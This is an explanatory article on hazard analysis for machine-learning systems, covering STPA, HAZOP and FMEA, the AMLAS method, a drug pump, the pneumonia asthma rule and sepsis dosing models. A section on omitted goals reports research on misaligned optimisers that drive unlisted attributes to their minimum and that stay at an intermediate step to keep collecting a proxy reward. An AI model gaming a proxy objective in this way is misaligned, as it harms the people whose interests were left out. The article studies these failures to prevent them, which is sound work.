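# Hazard analysis and safety constraints for machine learning: how missed hazards make systems unsafe

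## From hazard to safety constraint

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system can contribute to harm. Engineers in aviation, chemical production and medicine do it before or during design, and they turn each danger they find into a condition that the finished system must satisfy. The practice also applies to systems with a machine-learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Missing a hazard matters more with such a component, because a danger that nobody listed may be absent from both the training objective and the test data, so neither training nor testing catches it. Even a model that predicts pneumonia deaths accurately can contain a dangerous rule.

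Harm is the injury, death or other loss that engineers want to prevent. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm if nothing controls it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define it more strictly as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. In their example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant may or may not kill people, depending on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind or the distance, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude states that the system needs to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight", even though these can end in a loss such as a crash. They also exclude "brake failure" because it is only one cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from one cause tends to overlook the others.

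A safety constraint is a condition that the system's behaviour must meet to prevent a given hazard. Leveson and Thomas derive it by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". They add a second kind of constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, which requires the system to detect the violation and prevent a collision. A safety requirement is a constraint made specific enough to build and test against, and assigned to one part of the system. Inverting the hazard is quick, and most of the work and nearly all of the domain knowledge go into writing the requirement.

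### A drug pump, from harm to test

A patient-controlled analgesia pump is an infusion pump that feeds an opioid painkiller into a vein at a slow, steady rate (the basal rate) and adds an extra dose (a bolus) when the patient presses a button. The US Food and Drug Administration's white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* counts 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 through 2009 and mentions numerous reports of problems, including deaths.

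The harm to prevent is that a patient stops breathing, which too much opioid can cause. The FDA's 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* places the hazard in a broad category, "infusion delivery error", which covers too much drug, too little drug and late delivery. This example considers only too much drug. The possible causes the FDA lists include a pump so far above the patient's arm that gravity draws the drug down, a key that sticks while a nurse enters the dose, and software that corrupts its record of earlier boluses.

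Negating the hazard gives the constraint that the pump must not deliver more drug than the prescription allows. Nobody can test this constraint without a quantity, period and tolerance. *Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020), a public specification for a pump of this kind, supplies them. The pump must be able to hold any basal flow between 1 and 10 millilitres an hour and must stay within 0.5 millilitres an hour of the prescribed rate. If the measured flow exceeds that tolerance for more than five minutes, the pump sounds an alarm and cuts the flow. The specification's example of a bolus rule allows 1 milligram on demand at most once every six minutes, which limits on-demand doses to a total of 10 milligrams an hour.

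Even choosing a number like 0.5 requires judgement. An error of 0.5 is 5% at the top of the range and 50% at the bottom. Whether a dose 50% too large is dangerous depends on how concentrated the drug is, so a pharmacist or clinician has to decide.

The pump in this specification has no learned part. If a manufacturer let a trained model decide the timing and size of each bolus, engineers would train the model on simulated patients, rewarding pain relief and penalizing any bolus given less than six minutes after the last one. They would then test it on new simulated patients who press the button without pause, and pass it only if boluses were always at least six minutes apart.

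Neither that training nor that test covers air bubbles in the tube. If the engineers left air off their list, they would have written no constraint for it, and the model could get a perfect score while the pump pushed a bubble into a vein. This is a missed hazard. A misunderstood hazard is one the analysts listed but whose cause, context or limit they described wrongly or incompletely. Suppose they listed "too much drug" but considered only the flow rate. The FDA notes that a user may load the right medicine and enter the wrong concentration. If the vial is twice as strong as the concentration entered, a flow of exactly 5 millilitres an hour meets the flow requirement but doubles the dose.

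The line between a missed hazard and a misunderstood one depends partly on how broadly the analysts define hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the top-level list to about seven to ten hazards, and entries that broad nominally cover many events. "Too much drug" covers the wrong concentration, just as "collision" covers every crash. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A missed hazard requires a wider search, while a misunderstood one requires asking people who know the ward, the road or the drug how the listed event happens.

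### Three ways to search

The oldest of the common methods, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), came from the chemical industry and uses guidewords. A team goes through a process one flow at a time and applies prompts such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each. For a coolant flow, the team would ask what happens if there is no coolant, or more than intended. For every deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a University of York variant for information flows in software. Its prompts are omission, commission (something happens that should not), early, late and incorrect value.

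Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of a machine or the steps of a task. The analysts list how each can fail, trace what the failure would do, and score the failure, usually for severity and likelihood and often for how hard it would be to notice. They multiply the scores to rank the failures and decide which to fix first, although the scores are mostly rough judgements.

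In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first identify the losses and hazards. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they identify the contexts in which it would be unsafe, then work out why a controller might issue it in those contexts.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, all of which apply to the bolus command. Withholding a bolus is unsafe when the patient is in severe pain and the waiting time has passed. Giving one is unsafe when the patient's breathing is already slow. A bolus that would otherwise be safe can be unsafe if given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as four minutes after the last one. The command can also stop too soon or continue too long, for example if the motor keeps running after the full volume has gone in. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*,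 converts each type into a requirement: the controller shall give the command in one specified context, shall not give it in another, shall give it within a set number of seconds of one event, and shall stop it within a set number of seconds of another.

| Method | What the analysts go through | What they ask | Example on the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP and SHARD | Each flow or step in a process | What if this is missing, late, excessive or wrong? | The dose command arrives twice |
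| FMEA | Each part or step | How can this fail, and how bad would it be? | A valve breaks and the drug flows freely |
| STPA | Each command from a controller | In what context is this unsafe? | A correctly timed bolus goes to a patient who is barely breathing |

In the STPA example, every part works. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, make the same division: FMEA covers unreliable behaviour even where it is harmless, HAZOP covers failures that are also unsafe, and STPA extends to unsafe behaviour in which nothing failed. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the last group with the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. The sensors also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements omitted it, perhaps because the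 software was not due to be running then. But the programmers had started it early to spread the processor load, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. The claim calls for some caution, because they wrote the manual for the method and cite only a set of workshop presentations as evidence. A stronger argument for using STPA on machine learning is that a trained model can give a bad answer without any part breaking, since it still computes exactly the function that training produced. A worksheet for listing how each part fails has no obvious row for that. One can still adapt the older methods. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning in production, recommends asking of every model how its predictions may be wrong and what hazards would follow.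 It also warns that no technique guarantees a complete list.

### How a hazard reaches the learned component

Once a hazard has been identified, someone has to turn it into a safety constraint on the model. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a six-stage method for doing this. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car that must recognise stop signs.

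The first stage sets the scope. If the car misses a stop sign, it may drive into a junction and collide, so the engineers decide how many misses would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They use this limit, the number of signs per 1,000 miles, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance in bad conditions to derive three requirements for the object detector. It must detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The probability that it reports a sign where none exists must stay below 1% in each frame. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

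In the second stage, the engineers translate these into terms that fit a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, with a minimum of 0.90. The detector must keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscured signs and damaged signs. In the third stage, the engineers use the requirements to specify the data, which must include images for every viable combination of those conditions. The worked example used images from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that do not occur on UK roads. It also added synthetic images because heavy rain was too rare. In the fourth stage, the engineers choose and train a model. In the fifth, they verify it on separate and deliberately difficult images, such as obscured signs in fog and low light, and in the sixth they put it into the vehicle.

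A requirement's meaning can change at each translation. The 95% rule can apply to each sign separately or to all frames pooled together. If frames are pooled, a detector that never detects one sign in twenty could pass. The single score in the second stage has a similar weakness, since good results on false alarms can offset poor results on misses. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that a score of 0.90 ensures all three of the original requirements are met.

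A hazard missed at the first stage is a worse problem, because every later stage relies on the first being correct. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes the system safety requirements as an input and explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified them correctly. It leaves showing this to the safety case for the whole system, outside the safety argument for the learned component. The data requirements encode the model's safety requirements, and verification must support the claim that the model satisfies those same requirements. If nobody listed, say, a police officer who signals traffic to stop, then no requirement covers the officer, no labeller marks one, and the detector can score above 0.90 on every test without recognising one.

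This division of labour is reasonable, and the assumption is at least written down. AMLAS is also iterative, so an unexpected result in verification can send the team back to change the requirements. But the unexpected result is usually that the model fails a requirement already on the list.

York also has a method for the wider process, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Its second stage identifies hazardous scenarios, and later stages pass requirements down to components. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) find that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to write a clear safety requirement for a model, judge one, or show that it traces back to the level above. Hawkins helped to write both methods, which makes the criticism more credible. AMLAS concentrates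 on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. Hawkins and colleagues think that it may also benefit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while Paterson and colleagues note that large language models are not their main focus.

### The constraint as an inequality

Safety constraints have a standard mathematical form. Write $\pi$ for the policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, and $J(\pi)$ for how well it performs its task. For each listed hazard $i$, let $C_i(\pi)$ measure how much of that hazard the policy produces, and let $d_i$ be the most that the engineers will accept. The problem is then

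$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

For the pump, $J$ could be the hours a patient spends without serious pain. $C_1$ could be the number of boluses given less than six minutes after the previous one, with $d_1 = 0$. $C_2$ could be the probability that the dose in any hour exceeds the drug's maximum, with $d_2$ very small.

A missed hazard is hazard $n+1$. It has no term, so the optimiser can let it grow without limit, and will do so wherever that raises $J$ even slightly. A misunderstood hazard has a term, but $C_i$ measures the wrong thing or $d_i$ is wrong. For example, if $C_2$ were the average hourly dose across all patients, a policy could give ninety-nine people too little and one person far too much and still satisfy the inequality.

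Engineers can enforce a constraint in four places, one of which is the training data. They can add examples of a rare dangerous condition, as the stop-sign team did with rain, or remove examples of behavior they do not want the model to copy. This is fairly weak on its own. If a pump model's training data contains no examples of two boluses in quick succession, the model has none to copy, but it can still produce that sequence.

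The second place is the reward or, in supervised learning, the loss function, where engineers often replace the inequality with a penalty. They maximise $J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i C_i(\pi)$, where the weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much is subtracted for each unit of hazard $i$. The penalty does not forbid the hazard, so if an early bolus loses 5 points and its pain relief earns 8, the best policy is to give it. Some training methods raise the weight until the limit holds, and in others the engineers pick a weight and check it afterwards against the limit.

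The third safeguard is a run-time check. Ordinary software between the model and the motor compares the time since the last bolus with six minutes and refuses a dose if it is too soon, however the model was trained. The open pump specification distinguishes soft limits, which a clinician may override, from hard limits, which nobody may exceed. If someone tries to exceed a hard limit, the pump uses the typical value for that drug instead. Such checks use only sensor readings and settings, and they can introduce new hazards. The FDA's list of hazards includes warnings that appear so often that users ignore them, and limits so badly matched to the treatment that staff find ways around them.

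Human procedure comes last. In the open specification, when a monitoring program detects possible danger, the pump drops to a trickle that just keeps the vein open. Full infusion resumes only after a clinician checks the patient's vital signs and judges it safe. This depends on somebody being there, awake and not too busy. Its one advantage over the other three is that a nurse at the bedside may notice a danger that nobody listed.

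### Older evidence on requirements errors

Long before machine learning was used in hospitals and on roads, safety engineers argued that dangerous software usually meets its requirements, and that the requirements are at fault. Thomas (2018) asserts in a lecture that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents, but gives no count. Leveson and Thomas, also without a count, attribute the loss of the Mars lander and "hundreds" of other losses to flaws in system engineering rather than the failure of single components.

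The best-known figures come from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), on incidents in which control systems went wrong. Its analysis has not changed since the first edition of 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press report on the booklet, inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44% of 34 incidents. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. Specification errors therefore outnumbered design and implementation errors by about three to one. But 44% of 34 is only 15 incidents. HSE gathered the 34 incidents for the booklet, which was meant to raise awareness, and they concern control systems generally, with or without software.

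*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines a larger set of software errors from two NASA probes, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all of which engineers had classed as safety-related. Requirements were the most common source. Because engineers found the errors during integration and system testing, the study shows where dangerous errors begin but not what share of accidents they cause. It is also some evidence against the most pessimistic view of testing, since people who run a whole system can sometimes recognise bad behaviour that no document told them to look for.

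That kind of discovery continues after launch. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) write that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated, interactive or embedded systems during and after deployment. They reject the idea that a good process can establish all the requirements early on.

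## Pneumonia triage: an accurate model with a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Hospital care cost far more than home care, and patients with mild cases would usually be more comfortable at home. The researchers planned to train a model on hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of dying, using only the information available on arrival. Low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics, and high-risk patients would be admitted.

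*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models ranged from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of findings into a probability, to a neural network. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, with 46 variables that clinical experts had chosen, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, measuring what share of the patients predicted to survive had died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Among the roughly 30% of patients that a model rated lowest-risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

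The models differed more on a second dataset, of 2,287 patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.863 for the best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage, because logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training cases. A model made of readable rules scored 0.851, too close to the network's score for the test to distinguish them.

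### The asthma rule

The rule-based models came from a program that searched the records for "if-then" statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is low risk. On one of the datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying than those without it.

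Caruana, who had worked on the original project, describes this rule with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The paper gives no figures for this explanation, and some of the same researchers later offered it only as a suspicion, but it is medically plausible. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would send asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

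The team judged the neural network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression instead. Since the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had surely found it too. The team could have repaired that fault, for example by dropping the asthma variable or retraining without asthma patients, but nobody could read the network to see what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could fix it by changing one visible weight from negative to zero or a positive number.

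### Why testing could not reveal it

The test patients were a random sample of the same hospital records as the training patients. Asthma patients in the test set had therefore received the same intensive care, and most of them had survived. To decide who could go home, doctors needed an estimate of

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings}, \text{sent home}),$$

but the records could only supply

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings}, \text{the care such patients usually got}).$$

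The two numbers are probably close for a healthy 25-year-old, but they may be far apart for someone with asthma. In that case, a model that matched the second number more closely would score higher on the test but be more dangerous in use. More test records would not have helped if they came from hospitals that treated asthma the same way.

Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They noted that the ideal check, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical. They proposed instead to randomise which doctors received the model's advice and compare how their patients fared. Such a trial might have exposed the asthma rule, but only after some asthma patients had gone home. The hazard was therefore closer to a misunderstood one than to one that nobody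 had thought of, since the team had stated the assumption but did not know which patients it failed for until somebody read the rules.

### Reading the model

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a model that people can read one term at a time, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. With $p$ as the probability of death, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

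Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how much one variable adds to or subtracts from the risk score. Each extra point on the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The $f_{ij}$ terms cover pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, whose effects depend on each other. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them.

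The second graph showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. A clinician can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This doesn't change the other terms, because the model adds them together. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining would be less reliable, since the model could learn part of the same effect from a related variable such as wheezing.

The graphs also showed two suspicious patterns that the 1990s team had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got early and aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating both terms and probably editing them. These patterns are good evidence that the original decision to keep the network away from patients was right, because the asthma rule was probably not the only one of its kind.

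Reading a model's curves does not reveal every hazard. The asthma curve stood out because it contradicted what doctors know, but they would miss a dangerous curve that matched their expectations. The curves also do not explain why risk changes. Predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, which might reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or noise, and Caruana and colleagues warn against treating any of the curves as causal. Large models are also hard to read in full. Their second model, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six largest for each of three patients.

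### What editing has achieved since

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool that lets doctors change such curves on a screen, and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero, which gives asthma patients an average risk. They call this conservative, since the right value may be above average. They also edited a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by flattening a dip in its risk score for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked before they treated for sepsis, which would make these children look healthier in the records than they were.

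It is less clear who should decide whether to edit a model. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, and two of those five removed it anyway. One participant worried that anybody could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues added warnings, an edit history and an undo button, but concede that none of these prevents a biased or malicious edit.

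Accuracy on the original data is a poor measure of whether a rule has been repaired. *Editable XAI* (2026), a user study, reports 78.9% accuracy on the original kind of data when people could only read the model's explanations, 59.8% when they could edit them freely, and 69.9% when an AI system helped with the edits. Some of the drop may be damage, but the participants were moving the model towards guideline rules that the original data did not follow. A correct repair of the asthma rule would also lower the score on the old hospital records.

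*IDEA* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a method that turns a language model's decision into weighted factors that experts can change. Expert edits to the factors corrected 38 of 100 wrong predictions, while equivalent advice in ordinary language corrected 12. The experts worked only on cases known to be wrong, so the test did not measure whether they could find the errors themselves.

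Ordinary neural networks are harder to edit cleanly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes methods that change a network's weights to correct a behaviour without full retraining, and suggests using interpretability to remove unsafe behaviours. However, *Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) found that edits tend to reduce a network's general robustness, by an amount that depends on the editing method and the layers it changes.

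### Why more accuracy does not repair a missed hazard

In a talk, Caruana (2017) described a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical variables and an AUC of 0.95, and argued that it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports this argument, which also applies well beyond medicine.

Accuracy is an average over all cases, so a fault that affects a small group barely changes it. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the cases and the model's error rate in that group is $e_g$, the total error is $\sum_g p_g e_g$, and each group adds at most $p_g$. Wang and colleagues found that the pneumonia model rated patients over 100 as if they were decades younger. Correcting this affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their check and changed overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients. Nobody watching only overall accuracy would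 have noticed the fault or the correction.

Accuracy also usually counts all errors the same, which can be far from what doctors want, as Ambrosino and colleagues show. Their most accurate set of rules was right about 89.9% of the test patients, barely more than the 89.6% from calling everyone low risk. Of the 451 patients who died, it called 422 low risk. The clinicians wanted a death rate of only about 1% in the "low risk" group. To reach that rate, the team had to count a missed death as about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The resulting rules were right only 44.6% of the time, but of the patients who died, they called just 15 low risk.

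Changing the weights on errors works for a hazard that the team has listed and that appears in the records. It does not address the asthma hazard, because a "low risk" prediction for an asthma patient who survived in intensive care counts as correct, so there is no error to weight. The harm comes later, when a doctor acts on the prediction and the patient does not get intensive care.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 pneumonia patients all went to hospital and 100 of them had asthma. Two of the 100 died in intensive care, but 15 would have died at home. Model A, which has learned the asthma rule, classifies all 100 as low risk, while Model B, which has had the rule removed, classifies them all as high risk. The models agree about the other 900 patients and classify 810 of them correctly, wherever those patients are treated.

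| Invented example | Model A, with the rule | Model B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital records | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy if outcomes at home were known | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| Cost of errors on asthma patients, hospital records | 20 | 98 |
| Cost of errors on asthma patients, outcomes at home | 150 | 85 |
| Deaths among asthma patients if doctors follow the model | 15 | 2 |

Model A is almost ten points more accurate than model B, but 13 more people die when it is used. The cost rows count a missed death as 10 and a needless admission as 1. Model A still scores better when these weights are applied to the old records, or when the right outcomes are weighted equally. Model B scores better only when the measure uses both the right outcomes and the better weights, and a team has no reason to build that measure until it suspects that asthma patients depend on their treatment.

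### A theorem about omitted goals

A more powerful optimiser can make an omission from its objective more harmful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove this for an idealised machine. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the utility $U(s)$ of a state $s$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. The machine is given a proxy objective that rises with each of $J$ attributes, where $J < L$, and omits the rest. It pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. Each omitted attribute $k$ can fall as far as a floor $b_k$.

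The first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions that guarantee a bad result. Suppose that for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any such proxy and any $u$, however low, optimisation ends with utility at or below $u$, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness is also necessary, because without it this guarantee fails for some proxy.

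Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two they reward. So early success is weak evidence that an objective covers everything its designers care about.

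The result does not apply if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far, or if gains in one attribute can make up for any loss in another. It also fails if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, because a suitable proxy then rises only when true utility does. Regular changes to the objective can help too, if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react, and if the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among proposals to limit how strongly a system optimises. These remedies are hard to apply because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it is difficult to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

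The theorem does not strictly cover the pneumonia model, which only predicts and does not allocate resources. It fits better if a hospital uses such a model to cut costs as far as possible, since withholding intensive care from "low-risk" asthma patients would then be an obvious saving. The attribute omitted in the theorem corresponds to a hazard that has no term in the constraint formula.

An objective can also include everything relevant and still fail, which is closer to misunderstanding a hazard than to missing one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which the proxy gives a small reward for a step on the way to the real goal. The policy with the highest average reward stays at that step and keeps collecting the small reward.

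### Where better accuracy does reduce harm

Accuracy still matters. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in prediction could greatly improve care for a disease as common as pneumonia. They also improved the measure by having their model predict "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A "low risk" label would no longer count as correct for an asthma patient who survived respiratory failure in intensive care, but it would still count as correct for one whom doctors sent there only as a precaution.

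At the threshold Cooper and colleagues examined, the network would have admitted 42.6% of the 686 test patients, while doctors had admitted 59.2%. Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with 5 (1.8%) of the 280 whom doctors treated at home. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that following the network in US emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year, in 1994 dollars.

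Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, however, 132 had been in hospital, so their good results may have depended on hospital care, just as those of the asthma patients did. The network would also have admitted 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home, 3 of whom had a dire outcome. Their records did show how they fared without hospital care, so a more accurate model could have prevented harm. The numbers are tiny, but the accuracy argument holds in cases like these.

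A trial gives better evidence than either group because it measures what happens after doctors see a prediction. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors given a mortality model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without making patients worse off.

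## Sepsis treatment: sudden jumps in a drug dose

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection, and researchers estimate that it accounts for about one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluid. If blood pressure stays too low, they add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it by narrowing the blood vessels. The best doses of fluid and vasopressors are still unclear, so several research groups have tried to find them by applying reinforcement learning to hospital records.

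Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for hazards deliberately, whereas the pneumonia researchers came across the asthma rule because one of their models happened to be readable. They took a published sepsis model, worked out how its advice could contribute to harm, and retrained it with a constraint so that it would make one kind of dangerous recommendation less often. They also published enough numbers for readers to check how well the constraint worked.

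### A model with 25 actions

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) presented the model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They used the records of 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive-care stays. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and summarised each window in 48 numbers, such as age, blood pressure and test results. For each window, the model picks one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. Level 0 means no drug, and levels 1 to 4 are the four quarters of the non-zero doses in the records, from lowest to highest.

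The model is a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ when the patient is in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. Its policy is to recommend the action with the highest estimate:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The network gets 15 points when a patient survives and loses 15 when a patient dies. Smaller rewards during treatment depend on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and on lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The network learns from what doctors did and what happened next, without treating anyone during training.

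*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on the same model, bases the final reward on survival for 90 days instead of survival in hospital. Some patients who are unlikely to live choose to go home, and the old reward would have counted them as successes.

The reward did not penalize sudden changes in dose, although they were a hazard. The main check by Raghu and colleagues could not have revealed this hazard either, because it compared how often the model and the doctors chose each action, totaled over all patients and time windows. A policy that switched every patient between no vasopressor and the highest dose level every four hours could produce the same totals as one that kept half the patients on no vasopressor and the other half at the highest level.

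### Six hazards from the guidewords

Jia and colleagues began by drawing the clinical workflow. A doctor writes down a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and makes the final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Most healthcare advisory systems make their recommendation first. The team reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how much the model changes doctors' decisions.

Two safety engineers, one intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then applied the guidewords of SHARD, the York method for information flows, to the delivery of vasopressors. They found six hazards:

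- Omission: the patient gets no vasopressor.
- Commission: the patient gets a vasopressor without needing one.
- Incorrect: the patient gets the wrong vasopressor.
- Incorrect: a single dose is wrong.
- Incorrect: the dose changes suddenly from one to the next.
- Late: the vasopressor is delayed.

The hazard analysis did not list early treatment as a hazard because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help. That is a fair reason, but it also means that nobody examined what an early dose could do to a patient who should not have had it yet.

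The rest of the published analysis covers the effects of a sudden change in dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life (the time the body takes to clear half of it) of seconds to minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost at once. A steep drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, with a risk of stroke, kidney failure or heart attack. A steep rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat or fluid in the lungs. Clinicians avoid both by adjusting the dose gradually. Sudden changes in intravenous fluid matter less because its half-life is measured in hours.

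The guideword alone probably would not have produced this hazard. "Incorrect" prompts a team to ask whether a dose is wrong, but level 4 may be the right dose for a very sick patient. It becomes dangerous only because of the dose before it, and someone has to know that norepinephrine works this way. The team may also have known about the hazard before they wrote up the guideword search, since the 2020 paper already reports the jumps and the retrained model, and it argues from clinical practice without mentioning guidewords. The study is therefore better evidence that a hazard can be turned into a constraint than that teams can use guidewords to find hazards nobody had thought of.

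### Nineteen causes and six requirements

The team worked backwards through the workflow from the nurse to the input data and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose. Six arise at the bedside: a kinked line, a failed pump, a line that has come out, a bag of saline with no drug in it, a wrongly prepared dose, and a poor adjustment by the nurse. Three arise in the doctor's decision: the doctor may fail to check the current dose, may have prescribed a sharp change to begin with, or may accept one from the model because people tend to trust automated advice. Five concern the model's design and training, and five concern its input data, such as test results from the wrong patient.

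Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), contains the full worksheets and lists 21 causes because it separates drops in dose from rises. The distinction can matter because a kinked line lowers the dose but does not raise it.

To write requirements for the model, the team looked at the point where its output reaches the doctor. The failure they wanted to prevent there was the model recommending a sharp change in the dose. Requirement R0 addresses that failure directly, and R1 to R5 address its five causes in the model's design and training.

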